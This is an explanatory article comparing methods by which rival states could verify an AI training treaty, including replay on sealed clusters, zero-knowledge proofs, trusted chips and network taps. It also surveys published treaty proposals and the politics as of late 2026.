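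Occasional inspections would probably not be enough. Schneier on Security quotes a description of TEE.fail as a three-minute attack. At that speed, one team could attack all 2,048 servers of the Llama 3.1 405B run in a little over four days, not counting preparation. State B would need cameras or guards on the servers all the time.

Patches can fix many software flaws, and B can reject reports from chips with old firmware. However, Fabricked became public eight months after it was reported to AMD, and a government that found a similar flaw first could keep it secret for much longer. Flaws in the silicon are worse, because the owner usually has to replace the chip. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million H100s would cost $120 billion.

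Baker and colleagues point out that some devices have become more secure. Breaking an iPhone's startup protection, for example, used to be common, but publicly known methods now work only on phones that have missed several years of updates. They also think the existing protections in AI chips could turn out to be good enough. A state that wants to cheat secretly has to break the protections on every server without leaving a trace, which is harder than breaking them once in a laboratory. Still, I don't expect either country to base a treaty on the current chips alone.

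### Hardware built for verification

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEGs, are a proposal for more trustworthy hardware. Each AI chip would have a separate guarantee processor, which would check what the chip does and produce claims that others can verify. A secure enclosure would protect both and disable the device if somebody tampered with it. The guarantee processor can be much simpler than an AI chip, so its designers don't have to trade security for speed the way AI chip designers do.

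*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes three ways to get a hardware design that rival states would accept. Two of them are for the states to review an existing design, preferably an open-source one, or to create a new one together. In a joint project, each participant would have to justify every choice, which would make it harder to slip in a hidden weakness. Many people have already speculated that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards.

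The third way needs less cooperation. Each bloc would make its own guarantee processor to the same specification, and the device would lock if the two disagreed. China could rely on the Chinese processor and the United States on the American one. Both countries would still need to trust the enclosure, so Aarne and Petrie suggest putting one bloc's enclosure inside the other's. A remaining danger is that either bloc could deliberately shut down the chip by making its processor disagree with the other.

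A bloc could also build the enclosures for its rival's chips, because it would want them to be hard to open. This would not work for the guarantee processors, because a hidden flaw could let one side restrict the other's computers.

The two sides would also have to watch the factories. Aarne and Petrie propose stationing representatives of each bloc on site, sending the processors to randomly chosen testing centres, and closely examining about one finished device in 1,000. If a saboteur slipped in 1,000 altered devices, the close examinations would have a 63% chance of catching at least one. That chance falls to 9.5% for 100 altered devices and 0.1% for a single one.

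The factory check is useful against a secret frontier training run because such a run would need many altered devices. But Aarne and Petrie warn that stealing a model from the protected system might require only one altered device. To prevent theft, the two sides would have to rely mainly on the enclosure and on random distribution, which stops a buyer from obtaining a particular device.

The timescale is uncertain. Aarne and Petrie think a basic version could spread relatively quickly and that strong assurance would take longer, but they give no dates. Cankaya is more pessimistic about trusted processors in general, because securing a supply chain takes years even when only one government has to trust the result. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues similarly estimate that special verification chips would take six to ten years. In any case, the two countries would need another method for the millions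 of chips they already own.

### Who controls the replay cluster?

Replay can remove the need to trust the chips that did the training, but someone has to trust the cluster that repeats the work. If B supplies and controls the cluster, B can trust the results, but A has to put its weights, data and code on B's machines. If A controls the cluster, its secrets are safer, but B cannot see what the machines ran, and they might return the expected answer without doing any training.

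Baker and colleagues suggest dividing control of the building. B would provide the computers, operate them and protect them from tampering. A would control the room around them, search people as they leave, block radio signals and limit what information gets out. Representatives of the host country would accompany the inspectors everywhere, as in nuclear inspections.

An output limit works well for a large model. Suppose the weights take up a trillion bytes and a hidden channel carries 1 kilobit a second. Sending the weights would take 8 × 10¹² / 1,000 = 8 × 10⁹ seconds, or about 250 years. Even if B could compress the model to a sixteenth of its size, sending it would take about 16 years.

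An algorithmic idea is much smaller, so a ten-page description of a new training method (30,000 characters) would take four minutes to leak at the same speed. Cankaya thinks it is much more realistic to keep hidden channels below kilobits per second than to eliminate them. Such a limit may be enough for A's ordinary data centre, where the aim is to stop A from smuggling out the results of forbidden work. But one bit is enough to reveal whether A uses a particular technique, and Cankaya warns that even a few bits could matter in a cluster where B's machines handle A's secrets.

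A should also check the audit results themselves. If A has been honest, it knows that every segment should pass, so it can recognise a false failure. B's cluster could still send a message by failing some segments on purpose. Cankaya counts each deliberate fault as one bit, but the choice of which segments fail can carry more. With 459 segments and up to three false failures, B's cluster could choose among about 16 million patterns, enough to carry about 24 bits.

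Releasing a single verdict for the whole audit would cut this to one bit. However, a single verdict would be less useful because one genuine hardware fault could fail the whole audit. Cankaya proposes that the two sides agree on how many faults to tolerate before investigating.

### Letting rival clusters check one another

Cankaya's main proposal is to have at least three small clusters repeat the same work inside A's data centre. A trusts one, B trusts another, and a third party trusts the last. An audit would work like this:

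1. B sends a challenge through a one-way link, and A supplies the matching records.
2. Optical splitters, which are simple pieces of joined glass fibre, copy the inputs to all three clusters.
3. Each cluster checks the records against the earlier hashes, repeats the computation and produces a short verdict in a fixed format.
4. The verdict leaves the room only if the clusters agree.
5. A's equipment re-sends the verdict with different timing, to remove any hidden signal. Another splitter lets B confirm that A has not changed it.

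B relies on its own cluster to detect cheating, and A relies on its own cluster to detect an improper output from B's cluster, so neither has to trust the other's processors. Both have to trust the splitters and one-way links, but these contain no software and are much easier to inspect than a chip. Either side could also take one to a laboratory without warning.

Cross-checking protects only the official output. B's cluster still holds A's secrets, so the room has to block leaks by radio, sound and the power supply. Cankaya has not settled how to power the clusters safely or how to install them without giving one side an advantage. But three server racks may be enough, which would make the room much easier to guard than a data centre.

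The clusters also need different hardware and software, or one flaw could affect them all. A third party whose chips depend on neither American nor Chinese suppliers might be hard to find. A could also block an embarrassing verdict by making its own cluster disagree. The third cluster would help show which cluster was wrong, but the two sides would still need a procedure for investigating the disagreement.

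### A small device in charge of large ones

B might not have any fast chips that it trusts. China, for example, would face this problem if it had to replay an American run on NVIDIA hardware. Cankaya proposes separating the fast chips from a small, simple device that B does trust.

Suppose B wants to replay segment 300. The trusted device sends the starting checkpoint, code and data to ordinary AI chips, but not the final checkpoint that A declared. The chips rerun the training and return their result, and the device compares it with A's declared checkpoint. Sabotaged chips cannot copy that checkpoint because they do not have it.

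The end of segment 300 is also the start of segment 301, so chips that had already replayed segment 301 would already have received the answer for segment 300. The trusted device should therefore have the chips replay neighbouring segments in order or erase their memory between tests. If A supplied the chips, B would also have to make sure that they did not arrive with A's checkpoints stored on them.

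The fast chips need access to everything, so the trusted device does not protect A's secrets and A still needs the sealed room. The method works best with bit-exact replay, because any tolerance for mismatches would also help sabotaged chips escape detection.

Enclaves could do the replay instead, as in *Trusting What You Cannot See*. B would then have to guard a few enclaves rather than thousands, but a successful attack on one of them could still make a false result look valid.

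### Can A keep control of the replay?

*Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* proposes a way to learn something useful even if A keeps its code and data private. It relies on the idea that answering queries, unlike frontier training, consists of many small, separate jobs.

In a compartmentalised workload, A can divide the data centre's traffic into pairs of inputs and outputs. Each input and output must be below a size limit, and A must be able to produce each output from its input with limited computation. The model and its code are fixed beforehand, so they do not count towards the input.

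A million tokens of text take up about 2 megabytes. To reproduce one training step of a trillion-weight model, A would need the current weights and the optimiser's state, which take up about 12 terabytes, six million times as much as the text. A cannot hide this training state in the fixed model either, because the state changes at every step.

B would need to know the sizes, the amount of computation and whether the results match the recorded traffic, but would not need to read the text or the code. The paper argues that a data centre could not pass the test while doing a frontier training run, even with a training algorithm designed to evade it. Low-communication methods such as DiLoCo are the obvious candidates for such an algorithm.

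B could use this test on the data centres that A says are only answering queries, and then concentrate its more intrusive checks on the sites that A has declared for training. B could not use it to check whether A's declared training run was genuine, because honest training is supposed to fail the test.

Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* builds on the same idea but does not use replay. It proposes dividing the chips into small groups, limiting the traffic to each group and sending queries to the groups at random. B would no longer have to inspect the traffic or trust a replay cluster, but it would have to trust the equipment that enforces the limits.

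### Proofs move trust into the software

Zero-knowledge proofs remove the need for a replay cluster, but both sides have to trust the mathematics. For some proof systems, they also have to trust that the secret random numbers used in setup were destroyed, because anyone who keeps them can forge proofs. According to a survey that Cankaya cites, two families of proof systems avoid this setup but produce larger proofs.

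Mistakes in the equations are probably a greater danger than a failure of the mathematics. Programmers call the set of equations a circuit. Circuits that leave out a necessary condition, known as under-constrained circuits, have accepted false statements without producing any error.

Rounding gives a simple example. Take the finite field from earlier, in which the numbers start again at 0 after 96. The prover has to divide 47 by 10 and round down. It supplies a quotient q and a remainder r, and the circuit checks that

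47 = 10q + r

The correct answer is q = 4 and r = 7. The circuit should also check that r lies between 0 and 9. If the programmer forgets this check, the prover can claim that q = 9 and r = 54. Then 10q + r = 144, which becomes 47 after subtracting 97, so the circuit accepts the wrong quotient.

A circuit for training would contain many rounding steps, along with conditions for attention, the optimiser and the choice of data. B should have several teams write or check the circuit independently, and let outsiders attack it. A also has reasons to inspect it, since a mistake in the part that hides information could reveal A's weights.

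A bad circuit is easier to repair than a flaw in silicon. B can correct the circuit and demand a new proof about the same step if A has kept the records, but if A has deleted them, B may never find out whether an earlier proof was false.

### Tying a proof to real chips

A zero-knowledge proof does not identify the chips that did the work. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues use their network taps to identify them, so even the route that requires the least trust in people requires B's equipment inside A's building.

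Both sides also need to trust the tap itself. Baker and colleagues warn that, without strong precautions, one side could build espionage or sabotage functions into it. They recommend using a simple, open design that both sides inspect and taking apart a random sample of the devices.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* describes how to use taps that neither side fully trusts. Its device sends B only hashes of the traffic in and out of the data centre, and an optical splitter gives A a copy of whatever B receives. A can therefore calculate the hashes itself and check that B received nothing else.

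The device also has to stop A from hiding messages in parts of the traffic that the hashes don't cover. Network packets carry several numbers that the sender can choose freely, and A could encode a message in them. The device replaces these with random numbers that A and B generate together, so neither can control the result. It also changes the timing of the packets, because A could encode a message in the lengths of the gaps between them.

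This protects only the outer boundary. A could still do forbidden work inside the data centre, but it would struggle to get the results out through the tapped connections. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* therefore suggests extra taps on the internal network as a second defence.

*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* uses a similar boundary to check a model's answers. B picks an output at random, and A has to show that a permitted computation predicts it well from the recorded inputs. A better prediction leaves less room to hide other results in the output. As with the other taps, this works only if all traffic passes through the device, so a single hidden cable would defeat it.

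### What B learns, and what it still has to inspect

The routes reveal different things even when they work as planned:

| Route | What B has to trust | What A has to trust | What B learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing trusted chips | The maker's keys and design, and the guards around the servers | That the chips contain no hidden leak or off switch | Which software ran, usually including its source code, and the number of operations |
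| FlexHEG | The joint design, factory checks and enclosure | The same, and that B cannot abuse any power to restrict chips | Only what the agreed rules require |
| Replay on B's cluster | Its own cluster | The sealed room and the output limits | The verdicts, and the training code if its staff have to read it |
| Replay on rival clusters | Its own cluster and the optical parts | Its own cluster, the optical parts and the sealed room | The same as above |
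| Compartmentalised workloads | The taps and the limits on computation | That the taps send only hashes | The sizes of the jobs and whether they stay within the limits |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | The circuits and the taps | The circuits and the taps | Usually the model's architecture; with Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' design, its approximate size and number of layers |

Proofs come closest to hiding everything A wants to hide. Replay reveals little in principle, but a leak from the cluster could expose both A's weights and its methods. Trusted chips mainly expose A's source code, and an agreed third party could reduce that exposure by reading the code on B's behalf.

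All of these routes still require guarding the data centre. Cankaya proposes that the two sides continuously monitor who enters and which devices they touch, as well as the outer perimeter, the cabling of the taps, and any suspicious radio or sound signals. Inspectors would also check a random sample of the optical parts and seals, and confirm who made each device. With trusted chips, B could do without some of the taps but would have to watch the servers more closely.

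B also has to look for chips that A has not declared. Baker and colleagues suggest tracking chips from manufacture to destruction, and inspecting data centres during construction for hidden rooms. Cankaya leaves chip tracking outside the design, but accepts that the whole system depends on it.

The people involved may provide another check, because a large training run is hard to hide without their help. Meta named 529 contributors to Llama 3. Baker and colleagues propose interviews and protected channels for whistleblowers, but caution that a state could use a small, closely watched team and that AI may reduce the number of engineers it needs.

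## Why have treaty proposals mostly chosen replay?

Most published proposals for checking compliance with an AI treaty include replay, but only three of the eight in the table below make it central. The others list it as one option among several, leave it out or prefer proofs. Nearly all of them would put inspectors or monitoring devices inside the data centre.

### What the proposals choose

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI (2025), is the only one of the eight with a full treaty text. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require developers to get approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. The agreement would start with the United States and China.

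The AI Futures Project, a group that writes forecasts and scenarios, published *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026. It presents its recommendation as a story in which the two governments delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) from 2030 to 2040. *Verification Methods for International AI Agreements* (Wasil and colleagues, 2024) covers ten ways to detect forbidden training and secret data centres.

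| Proposal | Replay | Zero-knowledge proofs | Trusted chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shavit, 2023 | Main check on the transcript | Too inefficient for long runs | Firmware logs the weights, and inspectors look for tampering |
| Wasil and colleagues, 2024 | Not among the ten methods | Not among the ten methods | Chips that report their own use are one option |
| *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, November 2024 | One option, in a data centre both sides trust | Prefers special hardware that reveals only agreed facts | Useful for testing finished models, but perhaps too weak against states |
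| Baker and colleagues, 2025 | One way to check declared work | Promising, but impractical at frontier scale | One of six layers |
| Scher and colleagues, November 2025 | One of six listed methods | Not listed | One of six listed methods |
| AI Futures Project, July 2026 | Central, together with limits on network links | Too expensive | Relies on network taps and memory wipes |
| Cankaya, 2026 | First choice for now | Fallback for now | Not as a foundation |
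| Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, June 2026 | The prover re-runs challenged steps to prepare its proofs | Main method | Not as a foundation, though early users could rely on network cards that sign their records |

In the draft treaty, replay is optional. Article VII lists it alongside inspectors, cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, controls built into chips, and declarations of what the chips are doing. A technical body would choose the methods and could change them later, though the United States and China could each veto its decisions. If no method gave enough assurance, the chips would have to be switched off.

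The draft relies much more on access to the developer's work. Before a run above 10²² operations, the developer would have to report all its code and data to the technical body. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, after checking that the code used only techniques from an approved list. The inspectors could not take data away, but the technical body could ask for checkpoints and the finished model.

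The approved list would help with a problem that replay cannot solve, which is checking whether the declared code is really training code. The ban also makes replay cheap because it limits training runs to 10²⁴ operations. The training run for Llama 3.1 405B used 38 times that many. A run at the limit takes about 690,000 hours of H100 time at 40% of peak speed, so at $2 an hour B could repeat the whole run for about $1.4 million and would not need to sample parts of it.

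Three proposals favour replay, but two of them apply it mainly to inference, so the proposals give less support to training replay than their number suggests. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, monitored data centres may run only approved models with approved code, and a replay server recomputes a sample of their output. Cankaya's system is also designed around queries, although it can replay training steps. To monitor training, its taps would have to capture the gradients that servers exchange. Cankaya expects this to require either a monitored area as large as the whole cluster or taps that record random samples of the traffic.

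*AI 2040: Plan A* also restricts the connections between groups of chips, so that they can answer queries but cannot easily train together. If a rack of servers could send only 10 megabytes a second, it would need about 28 hours to send a trillion-weight model's gradients at one byte per weight, but it could still send about five million tokens of text every second. MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* reports experiments in which such limits did separate training from inference. The method requires measuring only the amount of traffic, not its contents. Its main weakness is against training methods in which groups of chips rarely communicate, such as DiLoCo.

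The proposals are not independent. Aaron Scher co-wrote both MIRI papers in the table. He also co-wrote *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), by Harack, Trager and colleagues, as did Miles Brundage and Onni Aarne. Brundage worked on the report by Baker and colleagues, and Aarne works on FlexHEGs. Cankaya thanks Scher and Baker for their comments, and the treaty's drafters thank Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2040: Plan A*. In such a small field, a judgement such as "proofs are too slow" can spread from one paper to the next without anyone testing it again.

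### It works with chips that already exist

The most practical argument for replay is that it doesn't require a new AI chip. Cankaya wants a system that states could install within weeks or months, using parts that manufacturers already sell. New AI hardware takes years to develop, and an agreement might be needed sooner.

But nobody has built the trusted cluster. Baker and colleagues list it among the main unsolved challenges, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order". The paper recommends starting work on such data centres early, because most of the methods it reviews need years of research.

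Shavit expected in 2023 that compatible clusters would be hard to maintain, and suggested a way to make them smaller. B could ask A for more detail about a segment, such as a series of extra checkpoints between two declared ones, with the model's error falling from each to the next. A would compute the answer in its own data centre, and a small neutral cluster would check it. This would work only if B could find questions that A could not answer with a false transcript, which Shavit leaves to future research.

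Replay also requires A to change how it trains. Su and colleagues consider bit-exact replay difficult to deploy in optimised training software, so their system accepts small differences. Making training deterministic slowed it only modestly in small tests, but the record-keeping could be a heavier burden on a cluster of thousands of chips.

Shavit's version also needs firmware changes, because the chips have to log their weights. These changes are probably feasible on some existing hardware. NVIDIA has used a similar firmware mechanism to limit cryptocurrency mining on its graphics chips.

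The argument favours replay only over new trusted chips, because the sampled proofs that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose would also run on existing GPUs with network taps added.

### It does not depend on one manufacturer

Cankaya thinks that rival states are unlikely to trust a commercial vendor to resist foreign governments, or even its own government. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues similarly object to trusted chips because only a handful of companies own the designs. With replay, B can repeat the work on machines that it built or bought itself, so it doesn't need to trust the chips that did the training.

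The drawback is that B's machines then handle A's secrets, and a useful idea about training might leak out even from a sealed room.

How serious this objection is depends on the treaty. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, inspectors see the code and data anyway, and the largest permitted runs are far below the frontier. *AI 2040: Plan A* would make much AI research public. In both cases, a replay cluster would add fairly little to what A already reveals. The risk would be much greater under a treaty that let companies keep competing at the frontier and required them only to prove they had followed certain rules. Such a treaty would probably be easier to negotiate in other respects, so the secrecy problem could matter most for the agreements states are most likely to accept.

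Shavit also warns that very strict verification can make states less willing to comply. A government might accept a small risk of being deceived rather than let a rival's computers into its best laboratories.

Arms control has many precedents for inspection, including hundreds of site visits under the START I nuclear treaty and more than 1,400 cameras operated by the International Atomic Energy Agency. However, those inspectors did not have to repeat a rival's secret computations.

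### B can ask new questions about old records

Suppose a treaty signed in 2027 limits only compute, and two years later both sides agree to check training data for instructions on making nerve agents. If A committed to its data in 2027 and kept them, B can run a new classifier over the old data on the trusted cluster without anyone having to repeat the training.

Cankaya considers this an important deterrent, because a cheater would have to guess what future software might detect. B can also keep some of its tests secret. Shavit compares this to the International Atomic Energy Agency's practice of not disclosing all its methods, and points out that A must commit to a transcript before it knows how B will examine it.

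Storing the training text for Llama 3.1 405B would cost about $1,400, at $90 for a 2-terabyte drive. The text was about 15.6 trillion tokens, or 31 terabytes at two bytes per token. Storing all 10,000 checkpoints would take nearly 1,600 times as much space, and B would need at least some of them to replay old segments.

B would also need suitable machines. Scher and colleagues note that AI chips typically stay in use for only a few years. To repeat a 2027 segment exactly in 2035, B would have to keep some of the old chips and software working, or use a much slower emulator.

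A might also object for political reasons. If later rules could apply to earlier runs, A would be storing evidence that might be used against it. The treaty would have to specify how long A must keep its records and which rules apply to them.

Other methods can share this advantage because it comes from the records. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose letting A prove that a public classifier flags less than an agreed fraction of its committed data. B could ask for a new proof when the classifier improved. Certificates from trusted chips could also identify the old data, as long as A still had the files. But replay is more flexible in practice, because B can run almost any program on the trusted cluster at normal speed.

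### Proofs seemed too slow

Ruling out proofs was one reason Shavit chose replay. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues quote Shavit as saying that such techniques "cannot efficiently execute computationally intensive programs", with long training runs as the example. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), Shavit then proposed that both sides agree on a neutral cluster.

That judgement was reasonable in 2023, when the first practical proofs of training covered a model with about 1,000 weights. Baker and colleagues later estimated a 500,000-fold overhead, which was probably far too high for inference, but proving even a fine-tuning step still takes thousands of times as long as running it.

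Even an overhead in the millions doesn't rule out zero-knowledge proofs, because A could prove a random sample instead of the whole run. Warnings about overhead in earlier proposals were usually based on A proving everything. In August 2026 a contributor to *AI 2040: Plan A* accepted that this had been an oversight, but noted that covering the text before each generated word would take extra work.

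Sampling is therefore a weak reason to prefer replay over proofs. B still learns more from each check with replay, because repeating a segment tests every number in it, while an affordable proof tests only a selection. Cankaya estimates that proofs would become statistically useful once A could afford hundreds to thousands of checks per audit. At the prices Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues project, that many proofs would be cheap for single operations but cost millions of dollars for full steps.

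The prices are also projections for a system that nobody has built. A government that had to sign an agreement next month could choose neither sampled proofs of frontier training nor a finished replay system, but engineers have at least replayed training steps on models with more than a billion weights.

### Cankaya's order of preference

Cankaya ranks the options most explicitly. Re-running the work on isolated machines is "tentative plan A" (unrelated to the AI Futures Project's scenario of that name). Zero-knowledge proofs are "tentative plan B" and would replace the isolated machines if the proofs became a better choice.

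For that to happen, proofs would have to take less computation and, ideally, hide the model's architecture and reproduce the exact rounding of real chips. Cankaya knows of a method that hides the architecture of image-recognition networks, but regards exact rounding inside a proof as an open problem. The design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues is meant to solve both problems for language models. If a prototype worked, it would meet most of Cankaya's conditions.

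Cankaya ranks trusted chips much lower, recommending that researchers strongly de-prioritise attempts to build general-purpose processors that two rival states can both trust. The overview is a working draft open to corrections, so this is one researcher's current opinion, not a settled position in the field.

Baker and colleagues think functions built into the chips could eventually leave the smallest margin of error, which is a reason to keep developing them. Such functions could measure most directly what a chip runs, whereas a verifier outside the chip has to infer this from network traffic, power use and a sample of replayed work.

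Power measurements show why the margin matters. In one of the six layers that Baker and colleagues describe, B first checks that the declared work is genuine, then compares the chip time it should have taken with an estimate of total activity from sensors such as power meters. If that estimate could be wrong by 5% in a data centre with 100,000 H100s, A could hide the work of 5,000 chips within the error. In a year, at 40% of peak speed, those chips could perform about 6 × 10²⁵ operations, more than Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B.

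A chip that logged all its work would leave no such gap. But if A extracted the chip's secret key, A could sign a false log with errors of any size. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that current chips have severe security problems, including untrusted suppliers, and expect that some would have to be replaced. They describe what chips could eventually offer, whereas Cankaya is planning for a treaty that might be needed soon.

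The two approaches can also be combined. Baker and colleagues intend each of their six layers to verify compliance by itself once fully developed, so a flaw in one need not ruin the whole system. The layers that depend on people, such as interviews and whistleblower programmes, could be ready first.

### Which reasons would last?

Some arguments for replay depend on the current state of technology, but others would still apply if proofs took little compute or both sides had chips they trusted.

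| Reason for choosing replay | If proofs became cheap | If both sides had chips they trusted |
|---|---|---|
| It works with existing chips | Still true, but proofs do too | Lapses once the new chips have replaced the old ones |
| It needs no common manufacturer | Still true, but proofs need none either | Lapses |
| B can re-examine old records | Still true, but A could also prove new claims about them | Still true if A keeps the files |
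| Sampling limits the work | No longer favours replay | Matters less, because chips can certify every segment |
| Inspection has precedent | Still true | Still true, since someone has to guard the chips |
| Proofs are too slow | Lapses | Irrelevant |

The slowness of proofs and the lack of trustworthy chips could be solved in time. Distrust between rivals is a more fundamental problem, but it is an objection to shared chips, not to proofs. Fast proofs would therefore remove most of the case for replay. They would also solve replay's worst problem, because A's secrets would stay on A's machines. A would still need its training to be deterministic if it had to reproduce its original calculations to answer a challenge.

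With trusted chips, A would not have to make its training deterministic, because nobody would need to repeat it. The chips could also prevent some violations. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes proposals in which a training run starts only after every party has approved it with a cryptographic signature. States might find such a veto harder to accept than an audit.

Old chips would remain a problem during the switch to new ones. Scher and colleagues argue that the danger comes from the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the world's total. If new chips made up 95% of computing power but the remaining 5% was enough for a forbidden run, B would still need a way to check the old chips. Replay could therefore be useful long after the first trustworthy chips went on sale.

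Estimates of when better methods could arrive differ widely:

- *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that engineers could design and test one version of FlexHEG hardware in less than two years and then add it to existing chips.
- In November 2025, Scher and colleagues thought that secure on-chip controls needed another two to five years of development, which would mean late 2027 to late 2030. Adding them to existing chips could take one or two years more.
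- Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect special verification chips to take six to ten years, or until 2032 to 2036, but think that a working demonstration of their proofs is possible by mid-2029.

These estimates cover different amounts of work. The longest includes manufacturing, certifying and installing a chip in every server, which is much more than building a tested prototype. The estimate for proofs covers only a proof of concept and comes from the people proposing the system. The dates are too uncertain to show whether proofs or trusted chips will be ready first.

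Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, the technical body could start with inspectors and replay, then add proofs or on-chip controls later. If A and B expected to change methods, they would need to agree early on which records to keep, because a proof system developed in 2029 could not check a 2027 run if A had deleted the intermediate states or never committed to them.

### Where the politics stands

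As of December 2026, no international agreement uses replay, zero-knowledge proofs or trusted execution to check AI training. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that neither the United States nor China was worried enough about superintelligence to stop its development, and that the political will for the group's proposed treaty did not exist. The group suggested starting with transparency and other confidence-building measures, then working up to the full agreement.

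Political interest has grown since then, though mostly in broad aims. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, but did not specify which tools.

On 30 November 2026 the UK Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, called for an international agreement to keep humans in control of AI. Britain plans to seek a "Manchester Compact" during its presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. According to the Prime Minister's Office, the compact would cover human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI. None of these headings specifies a way to check a training run. An independent check could be a replay, a proof, or an auditor's test of the finished model.

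Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that a verification method has to exist before negotiations begin, because otherwise states cannot include it in an agreement. States can also limit a treaty to what they can check. Scher and colleagues give the example of the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, which did not ban underground nuclear tests because they were hard to detect. An early AI agreement could similarly cover incident reports and tests of finished models, which do not require access to training records. Limits on training could be added once governments had a verification method they were willing to use.
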